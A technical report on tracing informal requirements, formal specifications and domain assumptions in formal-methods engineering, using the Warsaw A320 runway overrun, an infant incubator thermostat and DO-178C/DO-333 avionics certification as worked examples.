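# Traceability between informal requirements, formal specifications and stated assumptions

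## Requirements, specifications and assumptions about the world

Traceability is the practice of recording how the parts of an engineering project depend on one another, such as which design element satisfies which requirement and which test covers which element. In projects that use formal methods, engineers describe a system in mathematical notation and prove theorems about it, so traces must also connect each logical formula to the ordinary sentence it encodes. Some of these sentences state what the customer wants. Others are claims about physics, equipment or people, for example that a crossing gate closes within ten seconds or that drivers stop at a red light. A theorem about a railway crossing holds for the actual crossing only if those claims are true, and the theorem cannot establish them because they are among its premises.

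Engineers call claims about a system's environment domain assumptions. The world model of a proof is the formal description of the environment that the proof uses, and it consists of domain assumptions. Proposals for making AI systems safe also use the term "world model", often for far larger models. An auditor is someone who did not write the model and checks whether it and its assumptions are right. The auditor has the formulas and perhaps a set of trace links, each a recorded connection between two items, such as a formula and the requirement or assumption it encodes. The question is whether those links help the auditor notice that an assumption is wrong or missing from the model. Answering it requires terms that distinguish what people want to be true from what they claim is true.

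### The world, the machine and the argument that joins them

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and Pamela Zave, an American computer scientist, developed that vocabulary in the 1990s. Zave traces it from a joint paper in 1992, through a complete worked example in 1995, to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" in 1997. Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter then worked with them on a condensed "reference model", published in 2000.

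In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguishes the machine, which is the computer and software to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the world that the machine will affect. For an avionics system, the environment includes the pilot, the airframe, the surrounding air and the runways. The machine and the environment interact through shared phenomena, which are events and states in which both take part. A pulse from a wheel sensor is a shared phenomenon, but water on a runway is not unless the system has a sensor for it.

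The division between environment and machine gives three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, is a condition on the environment that the customer wants to hold once the machine is in place. A specification, S, is a condition on only the phenomena that the environment and machine share, so a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about aircraft or lifts. The domain assumptions, W, describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.

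Jackson's lift example shows how requirements, specifications and assumptions fit together. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the machine can't observe or move the car directly. It can only switch a motor and read a sensor in the shaft. Jackson assumes that the sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A machine that switches off the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop a rising car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the car actually travels another 14 inches, the machine still meets its specification, but the car stops almost six inches too high.

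The usual notation is

W, S ⊢ R

where the turnstile symbol means that R can be deduced from what stands to its left. (Jackson writes E for W, and some textbooks write D.) The reasoning that carries out the deduction is a satisfaction argument. Jackson insists on the turnstile in place of an ordinary implication, W ∧ S ⇒ R, because the implication, unless it were a tautology, would be one more claim about the environment. His relation is about deduction: someone who knows W and S, and nothing else about lifts, can derive R. This is what makes the scheme attractive to an auditor. If the derivation is complete, every fact about the world that it draws on stands somewhere in W.

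The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout that takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper, calls a statement indicative if it describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine", and optative if it describes the environment as people would like the machine to make it. W is indicative, while R and S are optative. The same sentence can be either. "The gate closes within ten seconds" is a claim to check by measurement if the railway has already bought the gate, and an instruction to a supplier if it has not. An auditor who cannot tell which the writer meant does not know what evidence to ask for.

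Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, sorts the claims more finely. Domain properties hold because of natural law or physical constraint. Domain hypotheses may fail; his example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. Expectations prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, usually of people, such as that the driver shall press the accelerator when he or she wants to start. Van Lamsweerde also connects the scheme to traceability. If an assumption stops being valid, the satisfaction argument identifies the specifications that have to change with it, but it does not help a team discover that the assumption has failed. *The engineering roles of requirements and specification*, a later paper, criticises the 2000 reference model for separating world from machine without explaining how the separation helps to assure that a system is valid.

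### Designations

A formula such as Mother(x, y) needs an informal rule to connect it to actual mothers. Jackson calls this rule a designation. It is written next to the formal term and lets a reader recognise what the term denotes. His example is "x is the genetic mother of y". He rejects "x is the mother of y" because it does not settle whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. He also rejects "flight" as a basic term for an airline system, because nobody can say in general whether a cancelled flight is a flight or whether two planes can fly the same flight. A designation is never perfect, but it has to be good enough for the world in which the system will operate.

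Definitions build new terms out of terms that already have a meaning, and they add no information about the world. In Jackson's warehouse example, a modeller can define the expected stock of widgets as the sum of all recorded receipts and issues, and designate the actual stock as the number of widgets on the shelves. The statement that the two are always equal is then a substantial claim, that there is no theft and no evaporation. If the modeller instead defines "stock" as the sum, W no longer contains that claim, and only the use of the word implies it. Jackson complains that definitions and claims look alike in one common style of using Z, a specification language.

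His most useful remark for an auditor is that readers without designations guess the meaning of each term from its name, then test the guess against the formulas. When a formula looks false, they revise the guess, and they challenge the formula itself only when no interpretation is left. A false assumption can therefore pass through several careful readings because each reader charitably finds a sense in which it is true.

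### The Warsaw landing as a textbook proof

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died, out of 70 people on board, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). For the first nine seconds on the ground the crew had no reverse thrust, the setting in which the engines help to slow the aircraft. Jackson used the case to illustrate the scheme, and teachers of requirements engineering have repeated it since. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides, reduce it to four statements:

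- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- W1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- W2: the wheel sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the sensors give pulses.

In symbols, R is Available ⇔ Moving, W1 is Moving ⇔ Turning, W2 is Pulses ⇔ Turning and S is Available ⇔ Pulses. To derive R, start with S, replace Pulses with Turning by W2, and then replace Turning with Moving by W1. A check by cases gives the same result. Of the sixteen combinations of truth values for the four basic statements, W1, W2 and S all hold only when all four statements are true or all four are false, and R holds in both cases.

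On a wet runway, a tyre at high speed can ride up on a film of water and slide without spinning, which is called aquaplaning. Moving is then true and Turning is false, so W1 is false. W2 and S remain true, because the wheels do not turn, the sensors give no pulses, and the machine correctly withholds reverse thrust. R is false, even though the proof is still valid and the software has no bug. Godfrey and his colleagues tell their students that proving things about a model is mathematics, while proving that the model is correct is an empirical matter. *A roadmap of Problem Frames research* (Cox, Hall and Rapanotti, 2005), a survey of work that grew out of Jackson's ideas, uses "validate" to mean checking a description of the world informally, and states that no stronger check exists.

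Each "if and only if" combines two claims, and aquaplaning breaks only one of them. On a flooded runway, an aircraft can move without its wheels turning, but turning wheels still mean that the aircraft is moving. The half of R that keeps reverse thrust off in the air depends only on the claim that still holds (if reverse thrust is available, there are wheel pulses, so the wheels are turning, so the aircraft is moving on the runway). The half that requires reverse thrust to be available to the pilots on the ground depends on the claim that fails. A single trace link from R to W1 would not show which half is at risk.

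The example also shows why W and S must be consistent. Suppose that an engineer learns about aquaplaning and adds to W that on some landings the aircraft moves along the runway with its wheels still, but leaves W1 in place. W now contradicts itself. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so both R and its negation follow. A proof checker would still accept the old proof of R, because adding premises never invalidates a deduction. Van Lamsweerde's satisfaction arguments therefore require all the premises to be consistent with each other. Cox and colleagues dismiss the corresponding criterion in the 1997 paper as a pathological case that a constructive method will not encounter. That may be right when one analyst derives one specification, but it seems less safe when several people edit a long list of assumptions over several years.

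### What the aircraft actually did

The accident report describes three braking devices, and none of them followed the textbook rule.

| Device, once the crew selects it | Condition on the main landing gears |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) | Compressed shock absorbers on both, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Engine reversers | Compressed shock absorbers on both |
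| Wheel brakes, primary mode | Wheel speed on both above 0.8 of a computed reference speed |

Reverse thrust, the subject of the textbook proof, depended on weight rather than wheel rotation. The domain assumption behind the real rule was something like "an aircraft on the runway presses down on both main legs", and the landing falsified that too. Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the approach path, so the pilots carried extra speed. They crossed 50 feet at 158.8 knots against a reference of 130, by then with a tailwind. The right main leg touched down 770 metres past the start of a 2,800-metre runway, and four seconds later the crew pulled the reverser levers to full. The spoilers and reversers began to deploy only when the left leg registered contact, nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots.

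Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculates how much weight was on the wheels. The University of Bielefeld's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw* notes that Clive Leyman had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace and that he estimated some of the aerodynamic figures from experience. By his calculation, at 149 knots, about the speed at which the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Each shock absorber needed about 6.3 tonnes to start compressing, so the pair needed about 12.6. The aircraft was on the runway, but the condition that stood for "on the runway" could not yet be true. Even with the wings level, he calculates, the braking sequence would have started about four seconds late.

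How much the water mattered to the delay depends on which account of the logic is right. Leyman writes that spoilers and reversers could also deploy with one main wheel on the ground and a wheel speed of 72 knots. If so, aquaplaning prevented deployment by that means, and Leyman thinks the official investigators underrated its effect. Under the rule in the accident report, the reversers could not deploy that way, and the spoilers needed fast wheels on both sides, a condition that a leg still in the air could hardly have met even on a dry runway. The report is not entirely consistent, since its history of the flight ties the wheel brakes to the 72-knot figure, while its description of the braking system states that the brakes do not use it. An auditor who traced S back to the public documents would therefore find more than one version of it.

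The textbook version describes one device where the aircraft had three, gives the wrong sensor for that device, and omits the speed and bank that kept the load on the left leg low. It also suggests a single cause, whereas Leyman declines to choose among crew, design and weather. He calculates that if the trigger had required one main leg and the nose leg, as on the later A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped in 2,745 of the 2,830 metres he takes as available, with no other change. He also calculates that, with the logic unchanged, a landing at the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual would have needed 2,225 metres.

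His figures do reveal an assumption that the textbook leaves out. He calculated that the braking logic worked at up to 23 knots above normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed crews 20 knots extra and Airbus's allowed 15, but this crew had 29. The statement about weight on the legs depended on an expectation, in van Lamsweerde's sense, about how fast pilots would land.

### Four faults

The simplest fault is a false assumption. For example, W1 is part of the world model and the proof uses it, but it does not hold on a flooded runway. A proof checker would not detect this. A trace link from W1 to an engineer's note that "wheels turn when the aircraft is on the runway" would not reveal it either, since the formula and the note agree. But the auditor could read the note, and a pilot who read it might well object.

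A missing assumption is hard to spot because it isn't written down. Some missing assumptions come to light when someone attempts the proof. Godfrey and his co-authors ask their students to derive "crossing traffic does not collide" from a specification under which crossing directions never have green together. The students cannot do this until someone adds that drivers obey the lights and that cars work. Other missing assumptions do not break the proof, because the modeller has built the assumption into the vocabulary, as with the widgets, or has no term for what it concerns. Whether an assumption counts as false or missing depends partly on phrasing. If W1 is rewritten as "on a runway without standing water, the aircraft is moving if and only if its wheels are turning", it is true as far as aquaplaning is concerned, but R no longer follows without the further premise "there is no standing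 water". The engineer's ignorance is the same in both versions, but only the rewritten version exposes it, because the proof fails.

An assumption may also be stated but not used. Suppose the team writes "there is no standing water on the runway" into its documents but keeps the original, unconditional W1 in the proof, which therefore does not use the assumption about water. An unused assumption is harmless if it is merely left over from an earlier design. This one is misleading, because an auditor who finds it will reasonably conclude that the team has dealt with water and given due warning about flooding. In fact, the proof implies that reverse thrust will be available on a flooded runway as on any other.

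Finally, a formal clause can misstate its informal source. Jackson's example is a valve indicator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which showed whether current was flowing to the valve's electromagnet when the operators needed to know whether the valve was shut. He blames the lack of a clear designation for "shut". A subtler misstatement would arise in the Warsaw case if a modeller designated "on the runway" as "both main shock absorbers are compressed". The assumption linking the runway to the shock absorbers would then be true by definition, so no landing could falsify it. The requirement that the reversers be available exactly when the aircraft is on the runway would be provable from the real rule in the accident report. But this formal requirement would also have held throughout the nine seconds in which the aircraft slid down the runway with no reverse thrust.

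## Trace links and what can be checked from them

To notice that a formal clause misstates its source, an auditor first has to know which sentence the modeller meant it to encode. A trace link supplies that information. Besides the two items, a full one records a type, which states how they relate, and a rationale, which explains why someone believes that they do. Tools use different names for the types, but most links that matter to an auditor are of four kinds:

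- Refines: a detailed requirement spells out part of a broader one.
- Satisfies: a specification clause or a piece of the design helps to bring a requirement about.
- Justified by: an item rests on a reason, such as a hazard, a measurement or a domain assumption.
- Verified by: a test, a review or a proof checks an item.

FRET is an open-source tool that translates requirements written in structured English into logic. Users can give each requirement any number of parents and children, but according to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), which describes using FRET on an aircraft engine controller, the tool does not define what the parent-child relationship means, formally or otherwise. Users can explain the relationship to human readers in the rationale and comments fields.

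### Tracing a requirement to its source

In the 1990s Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein defined requirements traceability as the ability to follow the life of a requirement both forwards and backwards. Forward tracing leads from a requirement to the clauses, code and tests that address it. Backward tracing leads from a clause or test to the reason it exists. A traceability matrix has a row for each requirement and a column for each clause or test, and a mark in a cell records a link. Reading along a row traces forwards, and reading down a column traces backwards.

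Backward tracing often stops at the requirements document. Gotel and Finkelstein's 1994 paper distinguished links from that document to the design and code from links back to interviews, meeting notes and older systems. According to *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle, 2024), the 1994 paper concluded that the links back to the source deserve more attention because they strongly affect a project's success. The 2024 review covered 77 papers and found that practitioners often consider such links too much work, and commonly record them only to comply with rules for safety-critical systems.

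Finkelstein (1991), in *Tracing Back from Requirements*, had already explained why formal methods do not remove the problem. If engineers derive a program from a specification by steps proven to preserve correctness, nobody needs a link to know that the two agree. But the specification merges statements from many people, some of these statements are inconsistent, and no proof covers the merging. He observed that in practice tracing tended to end with the customer's signature.

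Domain assumptions are probably harder to trace than requirements. A requirement at least has a customer who asked for it, but domain knowledge is often tacit, as Araújo, Araújo and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*. NASA's guidance on software requirements therefore asks engineers to write down their assumptions, along with the reason and source document for each requirement.

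### The incubator thermostat

The *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), a guide for avionics developers sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, specifies a thermostat for an infant incubator. The thermostat reads the air temperature, switches a heat source on and off, and sounds an alarm if the air becomes too hot or too cold. A nurse sets a desired range and a wider alarm range. The example is not meant as a complete specification of a real product, but it gives every domain assumption an identifier and a reason. The table shows the part that concerns heating. This report adds the link types, because the handbook expresses its links through the reasons and the order of its sections.

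| Item | Statement | Link | Reason in the handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-1 | The regulator keeps the air within the desired range | Justified by hazard H1, prolonged exposure to unsafe heat or cold | The nurse sets the ideal range for the infant's weight and health |
| REQ-MHS-2 | Air below the range: heat on | Satisfies SR-1 | None |
| REQ-MHS-3 | Air above the range: heat off | Satisfies SR-1 | None |
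| Latency | The heat command changes within 6 seconds | Satisfies SR-1; justified by EA-IS-1, EA-IS-2, EA-TS-2 | The air changes by at most 0.1°F in that time |
| EA-IS-1 | With the heat on and the incubator shut, the air warms by at most 1°F a minute | Supports the latency | Faster warming could outrun the thermostat |
| EA-IS-2 | With the heat off and the incubator shut, the air cools by at most 1°F a minute | Supports the latency | Faster cooling could outrun the thermostat |
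| EA-TS-2 | The sensor is accurate to 0.1°F | Supports the latency | The thermostat must switch quickly enough |

A matrix of bare links would connect SR-1 to REQ-MHS-2 and REQ-MHS-3 but contain nothing about air or sensors. The links would stay the same if the air in a smaller incubator warmed by 5°F a minute, even though it could then warm by half a degree in the six seconds before the heat went off. The matrix also would not show that SR-1 needs both clauses together, since a thermostat that satisfied only REQ-MHS-2 could turn the heat on and never turn it off.

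Engineers can record a satisfaction argument as a trace link with more than two ends that joins a requirement to all the clauses and domain assumptions the argument uses. Such an argument fails for SR-1, which requires the air to stay within the desired range, because the thermostat does not act until the reading is outside that range. Let U be the top of the range. The sensor may read 0.1°F low, so the air can reach U + 0.1°F before the reading passes U. REQ-MHS-3 then requires the heat command to go off, and in the six seconds allowed the air can warm by another 0.1°F. The air is therefore no hotter than U + 0.2°F when the command changes, but it may already be outside the range. Lempia and Miller presumably intend a small tolerance, but SR-1 does not state one.

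The table has no rows for the facts that determine what happens after the command changes. Jackson's lift example included an assumption about how far the car travels once the motor is off, but the thermostat example has no similar assumption about a heating element that stays hot. EA-IS-2 limits how fast the air cools with the heat off, but it doesn't rule out further warming, for example in direct sunlight. At the bottom of the range, the argument needs a heater strong enough for a cold room, and EA-IS-1 gives only a maximum rate of warming. (Its wording, that the temperature "will increase at a rate of no more than 1°F per minute", could also mean that the air does warm, but the recorded reason is only about warming too fast.) The argument also needs the heat source to obey the command, but the handbook's entry for the heat source reads "No environmental assumptions are made."

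The reasons for EA-IS-1, EA-IS-2 and EA-TS-2 explain why the thermostat needs each assumption. None gives evidence, such as the heater's power or a measured warming curve, that the assumption is true. Lempia and Miller treat assumptions as requirements that a system places on its surroundings, and they make the incubator as a whole responsible for the two warming and cooling limits. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the limits are then optative, and a statement of need is the right reason to give the incubator's designers. To check whether the air really warms that slowly, an auditor also needs a "verified by" link from the assumption to a measurement.

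### Checks that a program can run

A program can check a set of links without understanding any of the items. The simplest check lists every requirement that has no child, meaning that no clause is recorded as satisfying it. SR-1 passes, but one of its children, REQ-TH-1, requires only that the thermostat "shall set the value of the Heat Control". A thermostat that always set it to "off" would comply with REQ-TH-1. Lempia and Miller deliberately keep high-level requirements general and put the detail in lower ones. An auditor can therefore tell very little from the existence of a child about whether that child is sufficient.

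The reverse check lists every clause that has no parent. Such a clause may be a function that nobody asked for, or it may be a derived requirement, which designers introduce without tracing it directly to a higher-level one. In the handbook, a regulator that has failed stays failed until someone switches the power off and on. The safety requirements do not ask for this. The recorded reason is that operators should learn of passing faults. Lempia and Miller advise writers to flag design decisions as derived requirements, and with that practice the check only has to report parentless clauses without a flag. (They also call SR-1 "derived", because it came out of the safety assessment, although it does have a parent in the hazard.)

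The restart rule is also a good example of a "verified by" link. *ARSENAL* (2014) describes a tool that turns requirement sentences into formal models, and its developers tried it on the incubator. They used a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach, to prove that a failed regulator never returns to normal operation. When they added a sentence that let the regulator go from failure back to initialisation, the checker found a path to normal operation, which refuted the theorem. This is strong evidence about the sequence of modes. However, the reason for the rule depends on whether a nurse who restarts the incubator realises that something was wrong, which the theorem does not cover.

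In a third check, a tool can mark a link as suspect when someone edits either end after the last review. If an engineer raises the limit in EA-IS-1 from 1°F to 2°F a minute, the tool flags the six-second latency, and the same arithmetic now gives three seconds. This depends on a link between the latency and the assumption, which a matrix of requirements and clauses would lack. Such a check could have helped with the handbook itself. According to a footnote, the final specification will set the top of the sensor's range at 106°F, but the appendix has 105°F.

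Only an edit to a document triggers this check. If the manufacturer fits a more powerful heater and nobody revises EA-IS-1, no link becomes suspect.

Links can also reduce how much an auditor has to read. Nejati, Sabetzadeh and colleagues built a tool that follows the links from a safety requirement and extracts the relevant part of the design (*A SysML-based approach to traceability management and design slicing*, 2012). They proved the method sound for a class of safety properties, and in two case studies it substantially reduced the material to inspect. Experiments would be needed to show whether reviewers then find more faults. Because the tool works from the design model, it cannot extract anything the modeller left out.

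### Which faults the checks find

The checks are best at finding assumptions that are stated but not used. If assumptions have rows, a program can list those linked to nothing, but the list is only as accurate as the links. In the Warsaw variant where the team wrote down "there is no standing water on the runway" and the proof did not use it, an engineer might well have linked the sentence to the reverse-thrust requirement because it seemed relevant. The row would then look complete, and the program would not list the assumption.

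Checks for missing trace links do not find a clause that misstates its source. Lempia and Miller's handbook appears to contain one. REQ-MMI-6 sets the alarm's limits to the desired range, although the surrounding text clearly calls for the alarm range. An alarm with these limits would sound in ordinary use, because the regulator lets the air temperature drift just outside the desired range before it acts. No parent or child is missing, because the clause has an identifier and sits under the right function, which is the handbook's way of tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones.

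A range check would also pass the clause, because of what looks like a second error. The variable that holds the alarm limits has the same permitted values as the one for the desired range, with a lower limit between 96°F and 101°F, so the desired limits fit. The check would report an error only if someone corrected the clause, because a nurse's alarm setting of 93°F would then be outside the permitted values.

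People have to catch such errors by reading the two versions side by side. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) describes how the engine-controller team converted its requirements into FRET's language by hand and asked its industrial partners whether the results were correct. They met for an hour a month for ten months, with extra meetings when necessary.

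A false assumption can also have a complete row, with a reason, a parent and no recent edits. This matters because Lempia and Miller cite a textbook that names incorrect facts or assumptions as the most common kind of requirements error. Links can still show how much depends on an assumption. The handbook requires the probability of prolonged exposure to unsafe heat or cold to be below one in a billion per hour, and it allows the regulator and the alarm monitor each to fail with a probability of up to one in 100,000. That is acceptable only if the two rarely fail together, and both take their reading from the temperature sensor. If the sensor read five degrees low and reported its reading as valid, and the desired range ended at 99°F, the air could reach 104°F without setting off the alarm. The handbook describes that temperature as dangerous within minutes. With a table that links EA-TS-2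 to both functions, an auditor would know to ask for evidence about the sensor first.

A check on rows cannot find a missing assumption, because the assumption has no row. Some unlisted assumptions still appear in the text. SR-2, the alarm requirement, allows the system five seconds to sound the alarm. Its recorded reason is that the infant should be out of the incubator within 15 seconds and that a nurse can manage this in ten. The ten-second figure is a claim about people, and it may be the most doubtful claim in the specification. It has no identifier, and the section that lists assumptions about the thermostat's surroundings has no entry for the nurse. A program would find nothing wrong with SR-2, but anyone who has worked on a neonatal ward could question the figure after reading the reason. The heating element that stays hot is harder to catch, because the specification never mentions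 it. An auditor would notice it only by knowing about heaters or trying to derive SR-1.

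## Traceability in avionics when proof replaces testing

Trace links are optional in many software projects, but companies that write software for commercial aircraft usually have to keep them, because their main route to regulatory approval is to comply with DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published DO-178C in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway, 2015), part of a NASA project to reconstruct the reasoning behind the standard, reports that regulators recognised it in 2013. A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some of the usual tests with proofs. An auditor may therefore have a proof and a written justification for each of its assumptions, as well as the trace links.

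### From system requirements to object code

Systems engineers first decide what a system such as the brakes must do and assign part of that job to software. Software developers then write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. From these they design the software's architecture and write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. At each step the developers have to show how the result relates to what they started from.

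| Result | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | They comply with the system requirements and trace to them |
| Low-level requirements | They comply with the high-level requirements and trace to them |
| Source code | It complies with the low-level requirements and the architecture, and it traces to the low-level requirements |
| Object code | It complies with the high-level and low-level requirements, and it copes with abnormal inputs |

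Compliance and traceability are separate duties. In the incubator example, REQ-TH-1 traced to SR-1 but did almost nothing to satisfy it, because it required only that the thermostat set the heat control.

The number of checks depends on the software's level, which reflects how serious a failure would be. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 71 objectives at Level A, the most demanding, and 26 at Level D. Level E has none. At Level D developers must still trace high-level requirements to system requirements, but only one check on the detailed design remains.

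Without formal methods, developers test the object code against the requirements, then check that every requirement has a test and that the tests together exercise the structure of the code, for example by running every statement. If some code never runs, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is not supposed to run in this aircraft. Structural coverage is therefore a kind of backward trace, which finds code that no requirement accounts for but can't find missing code. If nobody wrote a requirement about aquaplaning, nobody wrote code for it either, and the tests can still run every line.

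### Conditions on a proof

Brown, Delseny and colleagues described a draft of DO-333 in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), when they belonged to the group writing it. Moy, Ledinot, Delseny and colleagues describe the published version in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013). Both articles define a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model, one whose notation has a mathematically defined syntax and meaning. The analysis can be theorem proving, model checking or abstract interpretation, in which a tool computes a cautious approximation of everything a program might do.

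When developers translate an informal requirement into logic, they must show by review or analysis that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the original, meaning that the informal requirement should hold whenever the formal statement does. For example, if the incubator's alarm must sound within five seconds, the formal statement may set a limit of four seconds but not six.

A conservative statement can still be wrong. The handbook's REQ-MMI-6 appears to be faulty because it sets the alarm's limits to the nurse's desired range, which lies inside the alarm range. If the informal requirement is only that the alarm sounds whenever the air leaves the alarm range, the clause counts as conservative, because air outside the wider range is also outside the narrower one. A reviewer would reject it only by remembering that the alarm should otherwise stay silent.

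For assumptions, the safe direction is the opposite, since the formal version should claim no more than the evidence supports. EA-IS-1 limits warming to 1°F a minute. If the modeller writes 2°F in the proof, the resulting bound on the temperature is looser than it could be, but true. If the modeller writes 0.5°F, the bound is tighter than the incubator can meet. Brown and colleagues never apply the word "conservative" to assumptions. The draft instead has a separate requirement to describe and justify each one, and Moy and Ledinot confirm that the published text has it too.

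The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Soundness does not protect against bad premises, including contradictory ones like those in the aquaplaning example. The draft therefore told developers to resolve any inconsistency among their formal statements before further analysis.

### Four replacements for structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how thoroughly tests have exercised a program, so it does not apply to a proof, which considers every permitted input. But developers also relied on it to expose missing requirements and code with no purpose, and a proof of one requirement exposes neither. DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four activities.

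Developers have to show complete coverage of each requirement. A proof does this for all the inputs its assumptions allow. Suppose a proof about the thermostat assumes that the sensor's reading never exceeds 105°F, the top of its range in the handbook's appendix. The proof then does not cover a reading of 106°F, which the handbook's footnote would permit. The supplement therefore ties coverage to the assumptions, which developers must know, understand and justify.

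The set of requirements must also be complete. Developers show that they have specified an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. Moy and Ledinot explain how a tool can do much of this by checking that the cases in a specification do not overlap, that together they include every input, and that each case mentions each output. Taken alone, the incubator's clauses for air below and above the desired range would fail, since neither specifies the heat command for air inside the range. A further clause that leaves the command unchanged would close the gap. The check would still pass if someone had swapped "on" and "off". It would also pass if nobody had mentioned a heating element that stays hot, because the element's temperature is not an input. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements, and developers complete the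 analysis with a manual review.

Under the draft, developers who could not demonstrate completeness could fall back on structural coverage, and some testing of the object code was expected to remain mandatory. Moy and Ledinot do not mention the fallback in their account of the published supplement, but they list tests of the software on its hardware among the activities that DO-178 requires.

To find unintended data flow, developers compare the inputs that affect each output in the code with those that should affect it. If the incubator's heat command depended on the alarm settings, this comparison would reveal it. It could also catch the REQ-MMI-6 error if someone who understood the alarm had separately recorded that its limits come from the nurse's alarm settings. If the list of intended flows came from the faulty clause, it would match the code and the comparison would miss the error.

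The remaining activity is to detect extraneous code, which traces to no requirement and includes dead code that can never run. The supplement asks for a review or an analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot justify this by arguing from the theory of computation that any tool that does not overwhelm its users with false alarms will miss some extraneous code. Such a tool is unsound, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. The other three activities already give some confidence that no reachable code does anything unintended, so reviewers can concentrate on unreachable code.

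### From source code to object code

Developers usually prove functional properties of source code, but the aircraft runs object code, so they must also show that these properties still hold after compilation (property preservation). One way is to qualify the compiler, which means demonstrating to regulators that it is reliable. Moy and Ledinot say this is rare because it takes so much effort.

The usual approach is to examine what the compiler produces. Coding rules can ban features that make the object code hard to match with the source, and suitable compiler settings keep the order of operations recognisable. Developers also have to verify any object code they cannot trace to the source. For some properties the issue does not arise, because tools can analyse the object code directly. Airbus computes a program's maximum running time and stack use this way.

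### Proof as a trace

Brown and colleagues describe how a proof can itself demonstrate traceability. Let H be a high-level requirement, L₁ to Lₙ the low-level requirements, and A the assumptions of the analysis. Forward traceability holds if

A, L₁, …, Lₙ ⊢ H

for every H. Backward traceability holds if each low-level requirement is necessary, so that removing it would leave some H without a proof. The formula resembles Jackson's W, S ⊢ R, but A typically contains ranges of data and properties of a processor where W contained wheels and runways.

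A proven trace is better evidence than a mark in a traceability matrix. An engineer can mark a clause because it seems relevant, but a proof either depends on the clause or does not. Testing whether a proof needs each clause can be too strict, though. Suppose a designer adds a clause to the incubator's specification that turns the heat off above the alarm limit, as a safeguard in case the ordinary clause fails. Air above the alarm limit is also above the desired range, so REQ-MHS-3 already requires the heat to be off. No theorem needs the safeguard, so the test would report it as untraceable, although the designer had a sensible reason for adding it.

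Derived requirements fail the test for a similar reason, since they do not trace directly to anything above them. Brown and colleagues state that no formal method can determine whether a derived requirement is right or needed. Reviewers have to judge that. DO-178C also requires software developers to pass their derived requirements to the systems engineers, including those who assess safety. In the incubator, the rule that a failed regulator stays failed until someone restarts it would go to people who could ask what happens if the nurse is busy elsewhere. This may be the most useful part of the scheme for finding assumptions, because it sends software decisions to people who know the environment in which the software will run.

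### Use by NASA, Airbus and Dassault

NASA expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 contained, and in 2012 it commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer. The resulting report, *DO-333 Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014), applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system, which calculates how the aircraft should pitch and roll to follow the selected path. The report concentrates on evidence that could meet the verification objectives of DO-178C, and NASA points out that it is not a complete certification effort. It can therefore show an applicant what the evidence looks like, but it does not test whether the evidence would reveal a mistake in the requirements.

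The proof method probably affects what an auditor must review. In abstract interpretation, the tool usually builds the formal model itself, so there is less hand-written logic to compare with the English requirements. For a theorem about what the guidance system should do, someone has to write that behaviour down formally. Any claim that one channel takes over properly from the other presumably needs assumptions about the link between them.

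Airbus has been moving formal methods from research into production since 2001. It has replaced some testing with "unit proof" for parts of the critical software on the A400M military transport and the A380 and A350 airliners. During detailed design, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a function contract, with a precondition on the inputs, a postcondition on the outputs and the permitted data flows. Once the C code is written, an engineer defines the proof environment. A tool extracts the code's actual data flows, and the engineer compares them with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code meets the contract.

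The tool also checks that each contract specifies a behaviour for all possible inputs. Engineers read the contracts to confirm that they give an accurate value for every output, and separately review the source code for unreachable parts. They also analyse how the compiler and its settings affected the object code.

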